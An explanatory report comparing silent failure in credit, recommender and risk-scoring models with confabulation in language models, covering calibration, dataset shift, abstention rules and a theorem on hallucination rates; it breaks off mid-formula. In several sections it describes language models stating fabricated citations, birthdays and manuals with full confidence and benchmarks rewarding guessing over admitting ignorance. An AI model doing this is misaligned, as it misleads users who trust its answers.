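# Do narrow predictive models fail silently in the way language models confabulate?

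## Narrow predictive models, confabulation and silent failure

A narrow predictive model is a statistical or machine learning model that outputs one kind of score, label or ranking, such as the probability that a borrower will default or an ordered list of films. Large companies run many of these models. Hemmadi reported in *Generative AI sucks at predictions. These new models could fix that* (2026) that TD Bank in Canada had built hundreds, each taking a team of up to five people about six months.

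Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are known to produce fluent falsehoods, which people call hallucinations or confabulations. Narrow predictive models do not write text, and some vendors conclude that their products "cannot hallucinate". How reassuring this is depends on whether such a model can still give a wrong answer that looks just like a right one and carries no warning. If it can, a second question is how closely that failure resembles confabulation in a language model. Both questions require some terms from psychiatry and statistics.

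### From inputs to a score, and from a score to a decision

A lender, for example, has records of past borrowers' incomes, debts and missed payments, and of whether each borrower repaid. Training a model on these records finds the weights that best predict repayment from the other data. For a new loan applicant, the model combines the same kinds of input with those weights and returns a number, such as an 8% probability of default within two years. The lender then makes the decision using a separate rule, such as approving anyone below 10%.

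A film recommender estimates the probability that a viewer will press play on each of several thousand films, based on what that viewer and similar viewers watched before. The streaming service sorts the films by probability and displays the top ten. The viewer never learns how the other films ranked and usually doesn't see the probabilities.

A behavioural risk model predicts what a person will do, such as whether someone on probation will be arrested again within two years. It might use the person's age and arrest record. A probation officer sees the result as a score, such as 7 on a scale from 1 to 10, and the agency's policy is closer supervision for anyone who scores above 6.

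Each system has a closed output set, which its designers fix in advance: a number between 0 and 1, an ordering of the films in the catalogue, or a grade from 1 to 10. The recommender therefore cannot invent a film. Each model must also return one of its permitted outputs unless someone has built in abstention, which means declining to answer or passing the case to a person when confidence is too low.

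A language model also computes probabilities, for the next token (a word or piece of a word). It selects one of the more likely tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. A setting called temperature controls how readily it selects less likely tokens. Every token comes from a fixed vocabulary, so a single step also has a closed output set. But a few hundred steps can produce almost any sentence, including a citation of a court case that never took place. In *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, an essay in Scientific American, Hicks and colleagues recall a lawyer who got into trouble in 2023 for putting such citations in a legal brief. They point out that nothing in the token-by-token process checks whether the text is true.

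Narrow predictive models and language models are becoming more alike in architecture. *Meet Mastercard's new generative AI model* (Flinter, 2026) describes a "large tabular model" that Mastercard is training on billions of card transactions, and compares its prediction of future transactions to a chatbot's prediction of the next word. According to Hemmadi, the Canadian bank RBC already uses a model trained on transactions in a system that helps decide how much credit to extend. So if narrow models are safe from confabulation, the reason must be what they output and how people use it, rather than their architecture.

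### What confabulation means

The word "confabulation" came to AI from clinical medicine, where it refers to a symptom of memory disorders. Bortolotti (2017), in *Stranger than Fiction*, describes Henry, a man with frontal brain damage who correctly reports that he is married and has four children. When someone asks how long he has been married, he answers "4 months", but the true figure is 30 years. When asked how he could have four children after four months of marriage, he says they were adopted, which is also false. Henry is sincere, but he has no reliable memory of these details and fills the gap with something plausible.

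Confabulated answers can be rich in detail. In *Observations on the Clinical Features of the Wernicke–Korsakoff Syndrome*, Kopelman (2023) reports on a patient with a severe memory disorder caused by thiamine deficiency after heavy drinking. The man said he had been in hospital for two days, when it had been about ten weeks, and described recent work weighing chickens and checking their quality. Such answers can also be hard to catch. *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness* describes MG, who was waiting for a brain scan. He told the radiologist that he had only come to accompany a friend, who did not in fact exist, and that the friend's neurologist had noticed that MG was unwell too and sent him along. The radiologist suspected nothing, because the story was ordinary and MG showed no doubt. *Effectiveness of a neuropsychological treatment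 for confabulations after brain injury* describes patients as having a "great feeling of rightness".

Researchers disagree about what makes an answer a confabulation. Some definitions require it to be false. Bortolotti prefers those that require only a lack of grounding, since a person without access to the evidence may be right by accident. She also quotes Max Coltheart and Martha Turner, who define confabulation as answering a question when one does not know or cannot access the answer, "rather than saying 'I don't know'". Healthy people do this too. In a study by Richard Nisbett and Tim Wilson, shoppers tended to choose the rightmost of four identical pairs of stockings, then explained their choice by features such as softness or colour.

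The most official definition of confabulation in AI comes from NIST, the US standards institute. The generative AI profile of its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) defines it as "the production of confidently stated but erroneous or false content" that may mislead users. NIST attributes the problem to the design of generative models, whose outputs approximate the statistical distribution of their training data and are sometimes false. The profile also covers text that contradicts the prompt or the model's own earlier statements, and made-up reasoning or citations that seem to justify an answer. It concerns only generative systems and does not address whether a default probability could count as confabulation.

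Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, use the word more narrowly, for claims that are "both wrong and arbitrary". Arbitrary means that the answer changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, when asked about the target of the drug Sotorasib, the same model with identical instructions sometimes correctly names the protein KRAS G12C and sometimes incorrectly names KRAS G12D. Because the answers vary, their method, semantic entropy, can detect confabulations by comparing the meanings of repeated answers. They exclude errors that a model repeats consistently because its training data contained a common misconception, as well as systematic failures of reasoning. These may look the same to a reader but have other causes.

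A rival definition points in nearly the opposite direction. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, start from confident incorrectness and then apply a test. They put the question again in other words, with other instructions or with other sampling settings. If any version brings out the right answer, they call the error a "semantic illusion", because the knowledge was evidently accessible. Only if no version does, and the model never expresses uncertainty, is the error a confabulation. By this test the wrong Sotorasib answer is *not* a confabulation, since the right one turns up on other tries. (Yarin Gal is an author of both papers, so the field's vocabulary is not even stable within one research group.)

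The definitions do overlap. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) describes asking DeepSeek-V3, a large open-source model, for a person's birthday three times, with the instruction to answer only if it knew. The model answered "03-07", "15-06" and "01-01". These answers were arbitrary, as Farquhar and colleagues require, and the right one never appeared, at least in three attempts. This is a clear example of what nearly everyone means by "confabulation", and the word will have that sense from here on: a fluent, specific and false output given with no sign of doubt.

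"Hallucination" is the more common word, but many dislike it. Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, object that a hallucination is a perception without a stimulus, and language models perceive nothing. They recommend "confabulation", while conceding that it is less familiar and evocative. De Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues (2026), in *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*, agree about text but would keep "hallucination" for speech recognition systems that transcribe words nobody spoke, because those systems do misread a signal. The Scientific American essay also rejects the perceptual metaphor and proposes "bullshit", in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech produced without regard to truth. On that view, a chatbot is bullshitting even when it is right. NIST reports that some commenters object to both "hallucination" and "fabrication" because they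 attribute human traits to software. "Confabulation" seems open to the same objection, though it at least avoids implying experience.

Researchers also disagree about what "hallucination" covers. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (Müller, Steiger and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of fourteen bibliographic databases that found no consistent usage. Kim and colleagues audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 thought hallucination should be kept apart from openly expressed uncertainty, and 4 said their own work had done so. The problem extends beyond text. *On Hallucinations in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Content for Nuclear Medicine Imaging* notes that earlier studies did not distinguish hallucinations from errors in general. A promise that a product cannot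 hallucinate could therefore mean several things, some of them trivial.

### Calibration

Text expresses doubt in words such as "possibly" or "I am not sure", but a score expresses confidence as a number, which can be checked by comparing scores with outcomes. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 20% of the cases scored 20% turn out positive.

If a model gives a borrower a 10% chance of defaulting and the borrower defaults, the forecast isn't refuted, because a 10% chance comes up one time in ten. If 30% of the borrowers with that score default, the score was wrong for the group, even though nobody can identify an individual borrower for whom it was wrong.

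The usual summary figure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. The analyst sorts predictions into bins of similar probability, measures the gap in each bin between the average prediction and the observed frequency, and averages the gaps, giving larger bins more weight:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{freq}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $n$ is the number of cases, $M$ the number of bins, and $|B_m|$ the number of cases in bin $m$. The term $\mathrm{conf}(B_m)$ is the average predicted probability in the bin, and $\mathrm{freq}(B_m)$ is the share of cases that turned out positive. *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) gives the general version, which uses the model's accuracy instead of that share. *An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2025) explains that the share of positives replaces accuracy for yes/no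 outcomes such as default.

Suppose a model scores ten borrowers. Five receive a 10% probability of default, and one of them defaults, which makes 20%. The other five receive 90%, and four of them default, which makes 80%. With one bin for each group,

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \tfrac{5}{10}\,|0.20 - 0.10| + \tfrac{5}{10}\,|0.80 - 0.90| = 0.10.$$

The model is off by ten percentage points on average and overconfident at both ends, but it is still very useful because it separates good borrowers from bad ones rather well. Low calibration error does not make a model accurate. A model that gave all ten borrowers the same 50% would have an ECE of zero, since five of them defaulted, but it would be worthless for deciding whom to lend to. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) makes the more general point that a constant forecast of the base rate (the overall frequency of the outcome) scores at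 least as well as honest prediction on the existing calibration measures.

The measured error also depends on the choice of bins. If all ten borrowers of the first model go into a single bin, the average prediction and the observed frequency are both 50%, and the error vanishes because the two mistakes cancel. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) warns of this effect. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) reports that the ECE of GPT-5.2 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, differed by up to about 13% in relative terms between 10 bins and 20, partly because the model's confidence reports clustered at a few values such as 95 and 100.

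### Changed conditions and missing outcomes

A model that is well calibrated on a test set may not be well calibrated on other data. Dataset shift is any difference between the data used to develop a model and the data it receives in use. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018), a study of methods for detecting shift, uses $p$ for the distribution of the training data, $q$ for the distribution in use, $x$ for the inputs and $y$ for the outcome. Two of the definitions below come from that paper, and the third is concept shift.

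- Covariate shift is a change in the inputs, while the risk at any given input stays the same: $q(x,y) = q(x)\,p(y \mid x)$. A lender that trained its model on salaried workers begins to receive applications from students.
- Label shift is a change in the base rate, while defaulters as a group and repayers as a group each look as they did before: $q(x,y) = q(y)\,p(x \mid y)$. Defaults rise from 3% of loans to 6%, with the same sorts of people defaulting.
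- Concept shift is a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes, $p(y \mid x)$, that a new base rate alone does not explain. After a jump in interest rates, an applicant with a large variable-rate mortgage carries a much higher risk than an identical applicant did a year earlier, while a tenant's risk barely moves.

Label shift is easy to confuse with concept shift because it also changes each applicant's risk. But by Bayes' rule, if the default rate rises from 3% to 6%, everyone's odds of default roughly double, so a lender that knows the new base rate can correct the old scores with one multiplication. Under concept shift, the lender has to learn the new relation from new outcomes.

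Those outcomes are often missing. A lender finds out whether a borrower repays only if it makes the loan. This is the problem of selective labels, where outcomes exist only for the cases that an earlier decision let through. A recommender has the same gap, since nobody clicks on an item that the service never displayed. If a credit model wrongly rejects reliable applicants, the lender never finds out that they would have repaid, and the next model trains on data in which the mistake does not appear.

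### Silent failure

A silent failure is a wrong output that has the usual form and confidence, so nothing in it alerts the user. Much ordinary software fails visibly. For example, a program that receives a word where it needs a number may stop with an error message. Rabanser and colleagues observe that machine learning systems "tend to fail silently", and in practice their operators rarely inspect incoming data for signs of distribution shift. *Algorithmic Robustness* (2023) describes systems that are "confidently wrong" and whose performance can collapse with little warning when conditions change.

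Wedding ring purchases tend to trigger current fraud models and cause many false alarms because the rings are expensive and people buy them rarely, according to Flinter. If the system outputs only a flag, a reviewer can't tell from it whether the buyer is honest or a card thief.

An auditor can also miss silent failures. Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026), in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, prove that two models can agree on every measure computed from their predictions on the test distribution, including accuracy and calibration, and still behave differently in use. In their proof, two models are identical except that one has a heavy weight on an input that is zero throughout the test data, so both return the same outputs in testing. When the input becomes nonzero after deployment, predictions flip in only one model. An auditor could find the difference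 in advance by reading the model's internals, but not by studying its test results. This is an existence proof, and Shakhovska and colleagues do not claim that deployed models typically contain such an input. They also show that an input that is nearly dormant in testing produces an approximate version of the same problem.

### Five criteria for the analogy

Calling a wrong credit score a confabulation is an analogy. People can argue about analogies at length without settling anything, but the definitions above give five criteria that can be checked against evidence.

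1. The output is wrong. For a label this means a mismatch with what happened. For a probability it means a mismatch with the frequency among cases that received similar scores. Bortolotti's preferred definition would drop this requirement, but both NIST and Farquhar and colleagues keep it.

2. The output has the form of a right one. The test is whether somebody who sees only the output, like MG's radiologist, could tell that something is amiss.

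3. The output shows no reduced confidence. Kim and colleagues count a text as confident if it does not explicitly express uncertainty. For a score, the equivalent is a probability as far from the base rate as the model gives in familiar cases, with no flag or wider error margin attached.

4. The error arises because the model must answer where its data do not settle the matter. This is Henry's situation, and the one in Coltheart and Turner's definition. It leaves out plain misinformation: de Boer and colleagues do not count it as confabulation when a language model repeats an error from its training data. A credit model that reproduces mistakes in old repayment records would fall outside for the same reason.

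5. The output contains invented specifics. Kopelman's patient supplied the chickens. Language models do something similar when programmers ask them for impossible code or for software that does not exist. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) lists version numbers, a quotation from a vendor's manual and a troubleshooting table, all made up, and finds confident fabrication to be the commonest way of going wrong in every model tested.

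An output that meets criteria 1 to 3 is a silent failure, whatever its cause. Confabulation also requires criteria 4 and 5, and even language models meet the fifth to varying degrees. For example, an invented manual can run to a page, while the false answer about Sotorasib differs from the true one by a single letter.

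## The statistical theory that links wrong scores to confabulated text

The fourth criterion is that the error occurs because the model answers where its data do not settle the matter. Classifiers have always done this, and statisticians know a good deal about when they fail. *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, by Adam Kalai, Ofir Nachum and Edwin Zhang of OpenAI and Santosh Vempala of Georgia Tech, applies this knowledge to text. Its central theorem links the rate at which a language model generates false statements to its error rate when classifying statements as true or false. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) revised the argument for *Nature* under the title *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

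### From classifying statements to generating them

The theorem concerns pretraining, when a language model learns to imitate a large body of text. It divides a finite set of plausible statements into a set $\mathcal{V}$ of valid ones, such as a person's true birthday or "I don't know", and a set $\mathcal{E}$ of errors. The sizes of these sets are $|\mathcal{V}|$ and $|\mathcal{E}|$. The training text follows a distribution $p$ that contains no errors, which is a generous assumption. The trained model has its own distribution $\hat{p}$. Its generation error rate, $\mathrm{err} = \hat{p}(\mathcal{E})$, is the probability that a statement drawn from $\hat{p}$ is an error.

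The second ingredient is an artificial classification task, the is-it-valid problem. Half of its statements are valid ones drawn from $p$, and half are errors picked at random, each with the same chance. A classifier has to label every statement as valid or invalid. Any language model can do this without further training, because it already assigns each statement $x$ a probability. The rule is to label $x$ valid if $\hat{p}(x) > 1/|\mathcal{E}|$ and invalid otherwise. The share of wrong labels is $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$, and tossing a coin would give 0.5. The theorem is then

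$$\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta .$$

The fraction $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$ is small whenever there are many more ways to be wrong than right, as with a birthday, which has one true date and 364 false ones. The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration. If $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of statements that the rule labels valid, then $\delta = |\hat{p}(\mathcal{T}) - p(\mathcal{T})|$, the gap between the share of the model's output that falls in $\mathcal{T}$ and the share of the training text that does. Requiring a small $\delta$ is a much weaker condition than requiring a low expected calibration error, because $\delta$ checks only a single threshold.

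The factor of two comes from considering the two possible kinds of misclassification. In the first, the model labels a false statement valid, which means it generates that statement with probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$. The statement appears in the classification task with probability $1/(2|\mathcal{E}|)$, so the mistake adds at least twice as much to the generation error as to the classification error.

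Now suppose the model labels some true statements invalid because it gives each of them too little probability, and that these neglected truths make up 30% of the training text. They are then 15% of the examples in the classification task. A calibrated model also puts 30% of its own output below the threshold. The neglected truths can account for almost none of that, because each receives at most $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, so nearly all of the 30% goes to errors. A model trained to imitate text must distribute all its probability, and where it cannot separate truths from falsehoods, it spreads the probability over both. Most of it goes to the falsehoods because there are more of them.

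In an extreme case, a model has never seen the birthdays of 100 people and gives all 36,500 possible statements about them the same probability. That probability is just below the threshold of 1/36,400, so the rule labels every statement invalid. It misclassifies all the true statements and none of the false ones, which makes $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}} = 0.5$. No statement lies above the threshold, so $\delta = 0$. The theorem gives a generation error of at least $1 - 100/36{,}400$, or 99.725%. The actual error rate is 36,400 out of 36,500, or 99.726%.

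Some models never generate errors, and the theorem has to allow for them. *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (Horokh and Rizzo, 2026), a set of notes on a lecture by Kalai at MIT, describes several. A model that always outputs "I don't know" makes no false statements, but its $\delta$ is close to 1, because the training text consists mostly of other things. The theorem therefore allows a model to avoid errors if it is badly calibrated. Pretraining tends to prevent such bad calibration, because if $\delta$ is not zero, multiplying the probabilities of all statements in $\mathcal{T}$ by some constant and renormalising would reduce the standard training loss.

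*Why Language Models Hallucinate* also describes a system that would never hallucinate. It consists of a calculator and a database of questions with their answers, and it outputs "I don't know" for everything else. The system is very narrow, but it avoids hallucinating because it looks answers up and abstains, neither of which a typical credit model does.

### Birthdays and facts seen once

A pretrained model's error rate on birthdays depends on how many birthdays it has never seen. Alan Turing's "missing mass" method estimates this from the training data alone, using the share of observations that occur exactly once. If a fifth of the birthday mentions in a body of text are of people whose birthday appears there only once, then about a fifth of new mentions will be of people whose birthday doesn't appear there at all.

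Kalai and colleagues call this share the singleton rate, $\mathrm{sr}$. For questions that have one right answer, chosen at random and unrelated to the answers to other questions, they prove that with at least 99% probability

$$\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; \mathrm{sr} - \delta - \varepsilon , \qquad \varepsilon = \frac{2}{m} + \frac{6\ln N + 35}{\sqrt{N}} .$$

Here $N$ is the number of training examples and $m$ is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, which is 364 for birthdays. The correction $\varepsilon$ shrinks as $N$ and $m$ grow. The paper gives the example of a 20% singleton rate and concludes that the model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. That figure is rounded, since the formula gives 18% with 100 million examples and perfect calibration. The bound is nearly the best possible, because the paper also constructs a calibrated model whose error rate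 would be at most 20.1% in the same case.

Capitals of countries appear often in the training text, so their singleton rate is near zero and models rarely get them wrong. Citations fit the theory less well. Most titles appear in many places because authors publicise their work, yet made-up references are among the best-known confabulations. Kalai and colleagues point out that the theory gives only a lower bound, so models can make more errors than it predicts, and they suggest that neural networks are poor at storing titles. This is reasonable, but it means that the singleton rate does not explain made-up references.

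The birthday result extends earlier work by Kalai and Vempala, who proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) that a calibrated model must err at a similar rate on "arbitrary" facts, those whose truth can't be determined from the training data. Their version had no prompts and no option to abstain. In *Innovation*, Das and Srivastava (2026) show that poor calibration mostly doesn't make a model safe either. They define innovation as the probability a model gives to statements outside its training data, and prove that in the Kalai–Vempala framework any innovation leads to hallucination with high probability, whether or not the model is calibrated. More training data alone doesn't help once a model innovates.

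For narrow models, the theory's assumptions matter more than its conclusion. Das and Srivastava follow Kalai and Vempala in assuming that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, so nothing in the data favours one over another. A credit model relies on the opposite assumption, that a new applicant will behave like similar past applicants. Innovation also has no straightforward counterpart in a credit model, because the outputs are all numbers between 0 and 1 and so are never new, while the inputs nearly always are.

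### Causes of error that both kinds of model share

The theorem links false text to misclassification, so the known causes of misclassification also cause false text. The table lists the five causes that *Why Language Models Hallucinate* covers. The paper does not discuss lending or recommendation, so the examples in the last column are this report's own illustrations.

| Cause | In a language model | In a credit or recommender model |
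|---|---|---|
| Facts without a pattern | A birthday that the training text never mentions | A film added this morning, whose catalogue number gives no clue to who will like it |
| Poor model | Miscounting the letters of a word, because the model reads text in chunks of several letters | A scorecard that adds up points, when risk is high at both very low and very high card use |
| Computational hardness | Decrypting a message without the key | Choosing the best set of ten films when the appeal of each depends on the other nine |
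| Distribution shift | "What's heavier, a pound of feathers or a pound of lead?", which resembles a more common riddle | Scoring students with a model trained on salaried workers |
| Bad data | Repeating a conspiracy theory from the training text | Learning from records that list repaid loans as defaults |

Only some of these causes meet the fourth criterion. When facts have no pattern, or when the applicant comes from a group the lender has never served, the data do not determine the answer. With a poor model, by contrast, the data may contain the answer, but the model cannot represent it. Bad data support a wrong answer, so they produce plain misinformation. Computational hardness seems the weakest match, since a trained model needs little computation to produce a default probability.

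The shared causes do not prove that classifiers confabulate. The theorem is that if a language model mislabels statements when used as a classifier, it also generates false ones. This conclusion does not apply to a credit model, which generates no statements. Lenders knew before chatbots existed that classifiers err when they lack the necessary information, and this is the only part of the theorem that carries over to credit models.

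There is one version of the theorem that comes closer to a closed output set. Suppose that each question has exactly one right answer among $C$ options and that "I don't know" is not among them. Then

$$\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; 2\left(1 - \frac{1}{C}\right)\mathrm{opt},$$

where $\mathrm{opt}$ is the lowest is-it-valid error rate that any model of the same type can reach. The calibration term is gone. Kalai and colleagues illustrate it with a trigram model, an old kind of language model that predicts each word from the two before it. Given "She lost it and was completely out of" or "He lost it and was completely out of", the trigram model sees only "out of". It cannot know whether "her mind" or "his mind" should follow, so it is wrong at least half the time if both beginnings are equally common.

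A credit model has the same limitation when two applicants differ only in something the lender did not record, because it must give both the same score. Fixing the permitted answers in advance does not remove this limitation. But with two options, the factor in the formula equals 1, and the theorem reduces to the claim that a model errs at least as often as the best model of its type. For a yes/no classifier, that is close to a tautology and hardly evidence of a deep similarity to chatbots.

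### Why guessing pays, and when to stop

Post-training, the stage that turns a text imitator into an assistant, could in principle teach a model to admit ignorance. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual grading discourages this. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that guesses a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, while one that abstains has none. Under this grading, abstaining is never the best choice, however unsure the model is. Nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit at most.

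They also compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions. The model o4-mini answered almost everything, getting 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini declined to answer 63.2% of the questions and got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong. o4-mini was more accurate overall, but it made nearly four times as many errors. When both models were told that errors carried no penalty, GPT-5-mini guessed too and was slightly more accurate than o4-mini, at 21.8% against 20.2%. This is good evidence that accuracy alone doesn't show whether a model scored lower because it knew less or because it guessed less. It's weaker evidence that benchmarks *caused* developers to build models that guess, because establishing that would require knowing how the developers chose among candidate models.

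Training and grading may not be the whole explanation. Müller and colleagues describe two others. The first is a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of hallucination on all possible inputs. The second is that post-training uses human ratings, and raters prefer answers that agree with them. A model trained on repayment records doesn't learn from human ratings, but a recommender trained on clicks learns from something similar.

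The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to penalise errors and to state the penalty in the question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points, where $t$ is a chosen threshold between 0 and 1. If the model's answer is right with probability $s$, answering beats abstaining when the expected score is above zero:

$$s - (1-s)\,\frac{t}{1-t} > 0 \;\iff\; s(1-t) > (1-s)\,t \;\iff\; s > t .$$

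With $t = 0.75$, the penalty is 3 points. (The 2025 version mistakenly gives 2.) An answer that is 80% likely to be right has an expected score of $0.8 - 0.2 \times 3 = 0.2$, so the model should give it. At 70%, the expected score is $0.7 - 0.3 \times 3 = -0.2$, so the model should abstain.

This rule is older than language models. C. K. Chow introduced the option to reject a case, meaning to leave it unclassified, in papers from 1957 and 1970, according to *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025). Chow's rule assigns a loss of 0 to a right label, 1 to a wrong label and $c$ to a rejection. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the solution for two classes: the classifier chooses the positive label if its probability exceeds $1-c$, chooses the negative label if that probability is below $c$, and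 rejects the case if it is in between. Multiplying the exam's three scores by $1-t$ and subtracting the results from $1-t$ gives a loss of 0 for a right answer, 1 for a wrong answer and $1-t$ for an abstention. These are Chow's losses with $c = 1-t$, so the two rules are identical. At $t = 0.75$, Chow's classifier labels a case only if one of the labels is more than 75% likely.

Lenders need a version with unequal costs, because a default usually costs more than a lost customer. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) gives the general rule, which is to reject whenever the expected loss from answering is at least the cost of rejecting. Suppose a default costs a lender 9 units and turning away a reliable borrower costs 1. If the probability of default is $d$, approval costs $9d$ on average and refusal costs $1-d$. The two are equal at $d = 10\%$, which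 is the cut-off in the earlier example. A single cut-off gives the lender no way to abstain when it is uncertain. If a loan officer can find out the truth at a cost of 0.5, the lender should approve when $d$ is below about 5.6%, refuse when it is above 50%, and send everyone in between to the officer.

Abstention is only as reliable as the probability estimates it uses. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) notes that Chow's rule is optimal only when the exact probabilities are known, which never happens in practice. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites work by Fumera and colleagues in which the rule performed poorly when the estimates were far off. Language models show the same weakness. Kalai and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 the SimpleQA questions and stated the error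 penalties. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero, so each would have done better by declining every question. A confidence threshold lets silent failures through, and only experiments can show how often narrow models are confident in unfamiliar conditions.

### Whether a probability can be false

A serious objection to treating wrong scores and false text as the same kind of thing is that a calibrated score asserts nothing false, even when the less likely outcome occurs. If a calibrated credit model gives a borrower a 20% chance of default and the borrower defaults, the score was not false, because one in five such borrowers is expected to default. A chatbot that states the wrong birthday has asserted something false, but it would not be confabulating if it said it was only 1/365 certain of the date.

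The objection is right about the number, but the same is true of the probabilities inside a language model. To prove that the birthday bound is nearly tight, Kalai and colleagues use a model that gives every possible date the same probability when it has not seen a person's birthday. These probabilities are perfectly calibrated. The falsehood arises when the system picks one date and prints it without the 1/365. Similarly, when a credit model returns 20%, a lender's cut-off turns this into "declined" or "high risk", and the applicant sees only that label.

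Whether applying the cut-off produces a false claim depends on the wording. A lender that declines everyone with a predicted risk of default above 10% need not believe that they will default. Of the applicants at 20%, four in five would have repaid, and the lender may know this and still find the loans unprofitable. The refusal is then a decision about costs, and calling it false seems wrong. But if the lender's screen labels these applicants "will default", the label is false for most of them. Lending also differs from chat because the score usually stays on file, where an analyst can compare it with outcomes, while a reader of sampled text sees no such record.

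Calibration also protects less than the objection implies, because it holds only on average across a population. Imagine 1,000 applicants who are all given a 20% predicted risk of default. Half are seasonal workers with steady employers, of whom 5% would default, and half are people whose industry is collapsing, of whom 35% would. The average is 20%, so the score is calibrated, but it is wrong for both groups. A lender with a 10% cut-off would reject all 1,000, including 500 seasonal workers who were well within its limit. Because of selective labels, it would not discover the mistake, since it never sees whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid.

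A low calibration error also does not rule out confabulation in text. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a model that is always wrong and always states 0% confidence. Its calibration error is zero, but a user who ignores the confidence figure gets only false answers. Kalai and colleagues call their own division of answers into right, wrong and abstaining "deliberately simple". *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) instead proposes graded notions of hallucination, which would suit probabilities better than a strict split between valid statements and errors.

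Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, study a model that outputs only confidence scores. It estimates how likely an item is to belong to a list of facts, when the facts are random and form a tiny part of all plausible claims. The model has seen the whole list, but its memory is too small to store it exactly. Guo and Li prove that, under the standard logarithmic loss, the best use of the memory is to give high confidence to every fact and the same high confidence to a fraction of the non-facts, rather than to forget some facts or give middling scores to everything. They found this tendency in small models trained on random strings and in larger ones fine-tuned on real book numbers (ISBNs).

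These wrong scores arise without any sampling step or cut-off. Even if 90% is read as only a probability, a user cannot tell the non-facts with that score from the facts. Adding a threshold does not remove the problem, since Guo and Li show that, for a given amount of memory, any thresholded score must trade false alarms against forgotten facts. The result applies to memorising random facts, so it is relevant to a fraud model that has to store which of many card numbers were stolen. It is much less relevant to default risk, where the model's purpose is to find a pattern.

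## Experiments on confidence outside the training data

A default model will score any applicant, including people unlike anyone in its training data. It applies the same arithmetic to unfamiliar values as to familiar ones and outputs a probability.

### One applicant, two models

Suppose a lender's past borrowers all had debt-to-income ratios (monthly debt payments divided by monthly income) between 0.10 and 0.45. The lender fits a logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs to get the log-odds of default, meaning the logarithm of the odds. To keep the example small, the ratio $r$ is the only input and the fitted log-odds are $-4 + 6r$. The probability of default is then

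$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(-4 + 6r)}} .$$

The predicted probability ranges from 3% to 21% for the borrowers in the records. For an applicant with a ratio of 0.90, the log-odds are $-4 + 5.4 = 1.4$, and the model returns 80%.

The lender also fits a decision tree to the same records. A tree splits the borrowers into groups, called leaves, and gives each applicant the default rate of the leaf they land in. The top leaf holds everyone with a ratio above 0.40, and about 20% of those borrowers defaulted. The new applicant lands in that leaf, so the tree returns 20%. It would return the same 20% for a ratio of 9.0, which might be the result of a misplaced decimal point. The logistic model would return almost exactly 100% for that ratio.

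At least one of the two scores for the 0.90 applicant must be badly wrong, and the records don't show which. Both scores are ordinary percentages, and neither model gives a warning. A lender willing to accept risks of up to 30% would approve this person using the tree and refuse them using the regression. A statistician could attach a margin of error to the 80%, and it would be wide this far from the training data. But the usual margin is calculated on the assumption that the straight line in the formula continues beyond 0.45, which nobody has checked.

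The 80% could still be exactly right, if the log-odds of default keep rising in a straight line. Extrapolation assumes a particular shape for the relation, and a simple model with the right shape stays calibrated however unusual the applicants become.

### Neural networks far from their data

Although neural networks can fit curves, a common type behaves just like a straight line far enough from its training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) prove this in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* for networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass positive numbers through and replace negative ones with zero.

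Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions. Inside each region it is simply a weighted sum plus a constant for each class, and only at the borders do the weights change. Now take some input $x$ and multiply all its values by a growing number $\alpha$. There are only finitely many regions, so the input eventually enters one that it never leaves. If classes $j$ and $k$ have weights $v_j$ and $v_k$ and constants $a_j$ and $a_k$ in that last region, the gap between their scores is

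$$\alpha\,(v_j - v_k)\cdot x \; + \; (a_j - a_k) ,$$

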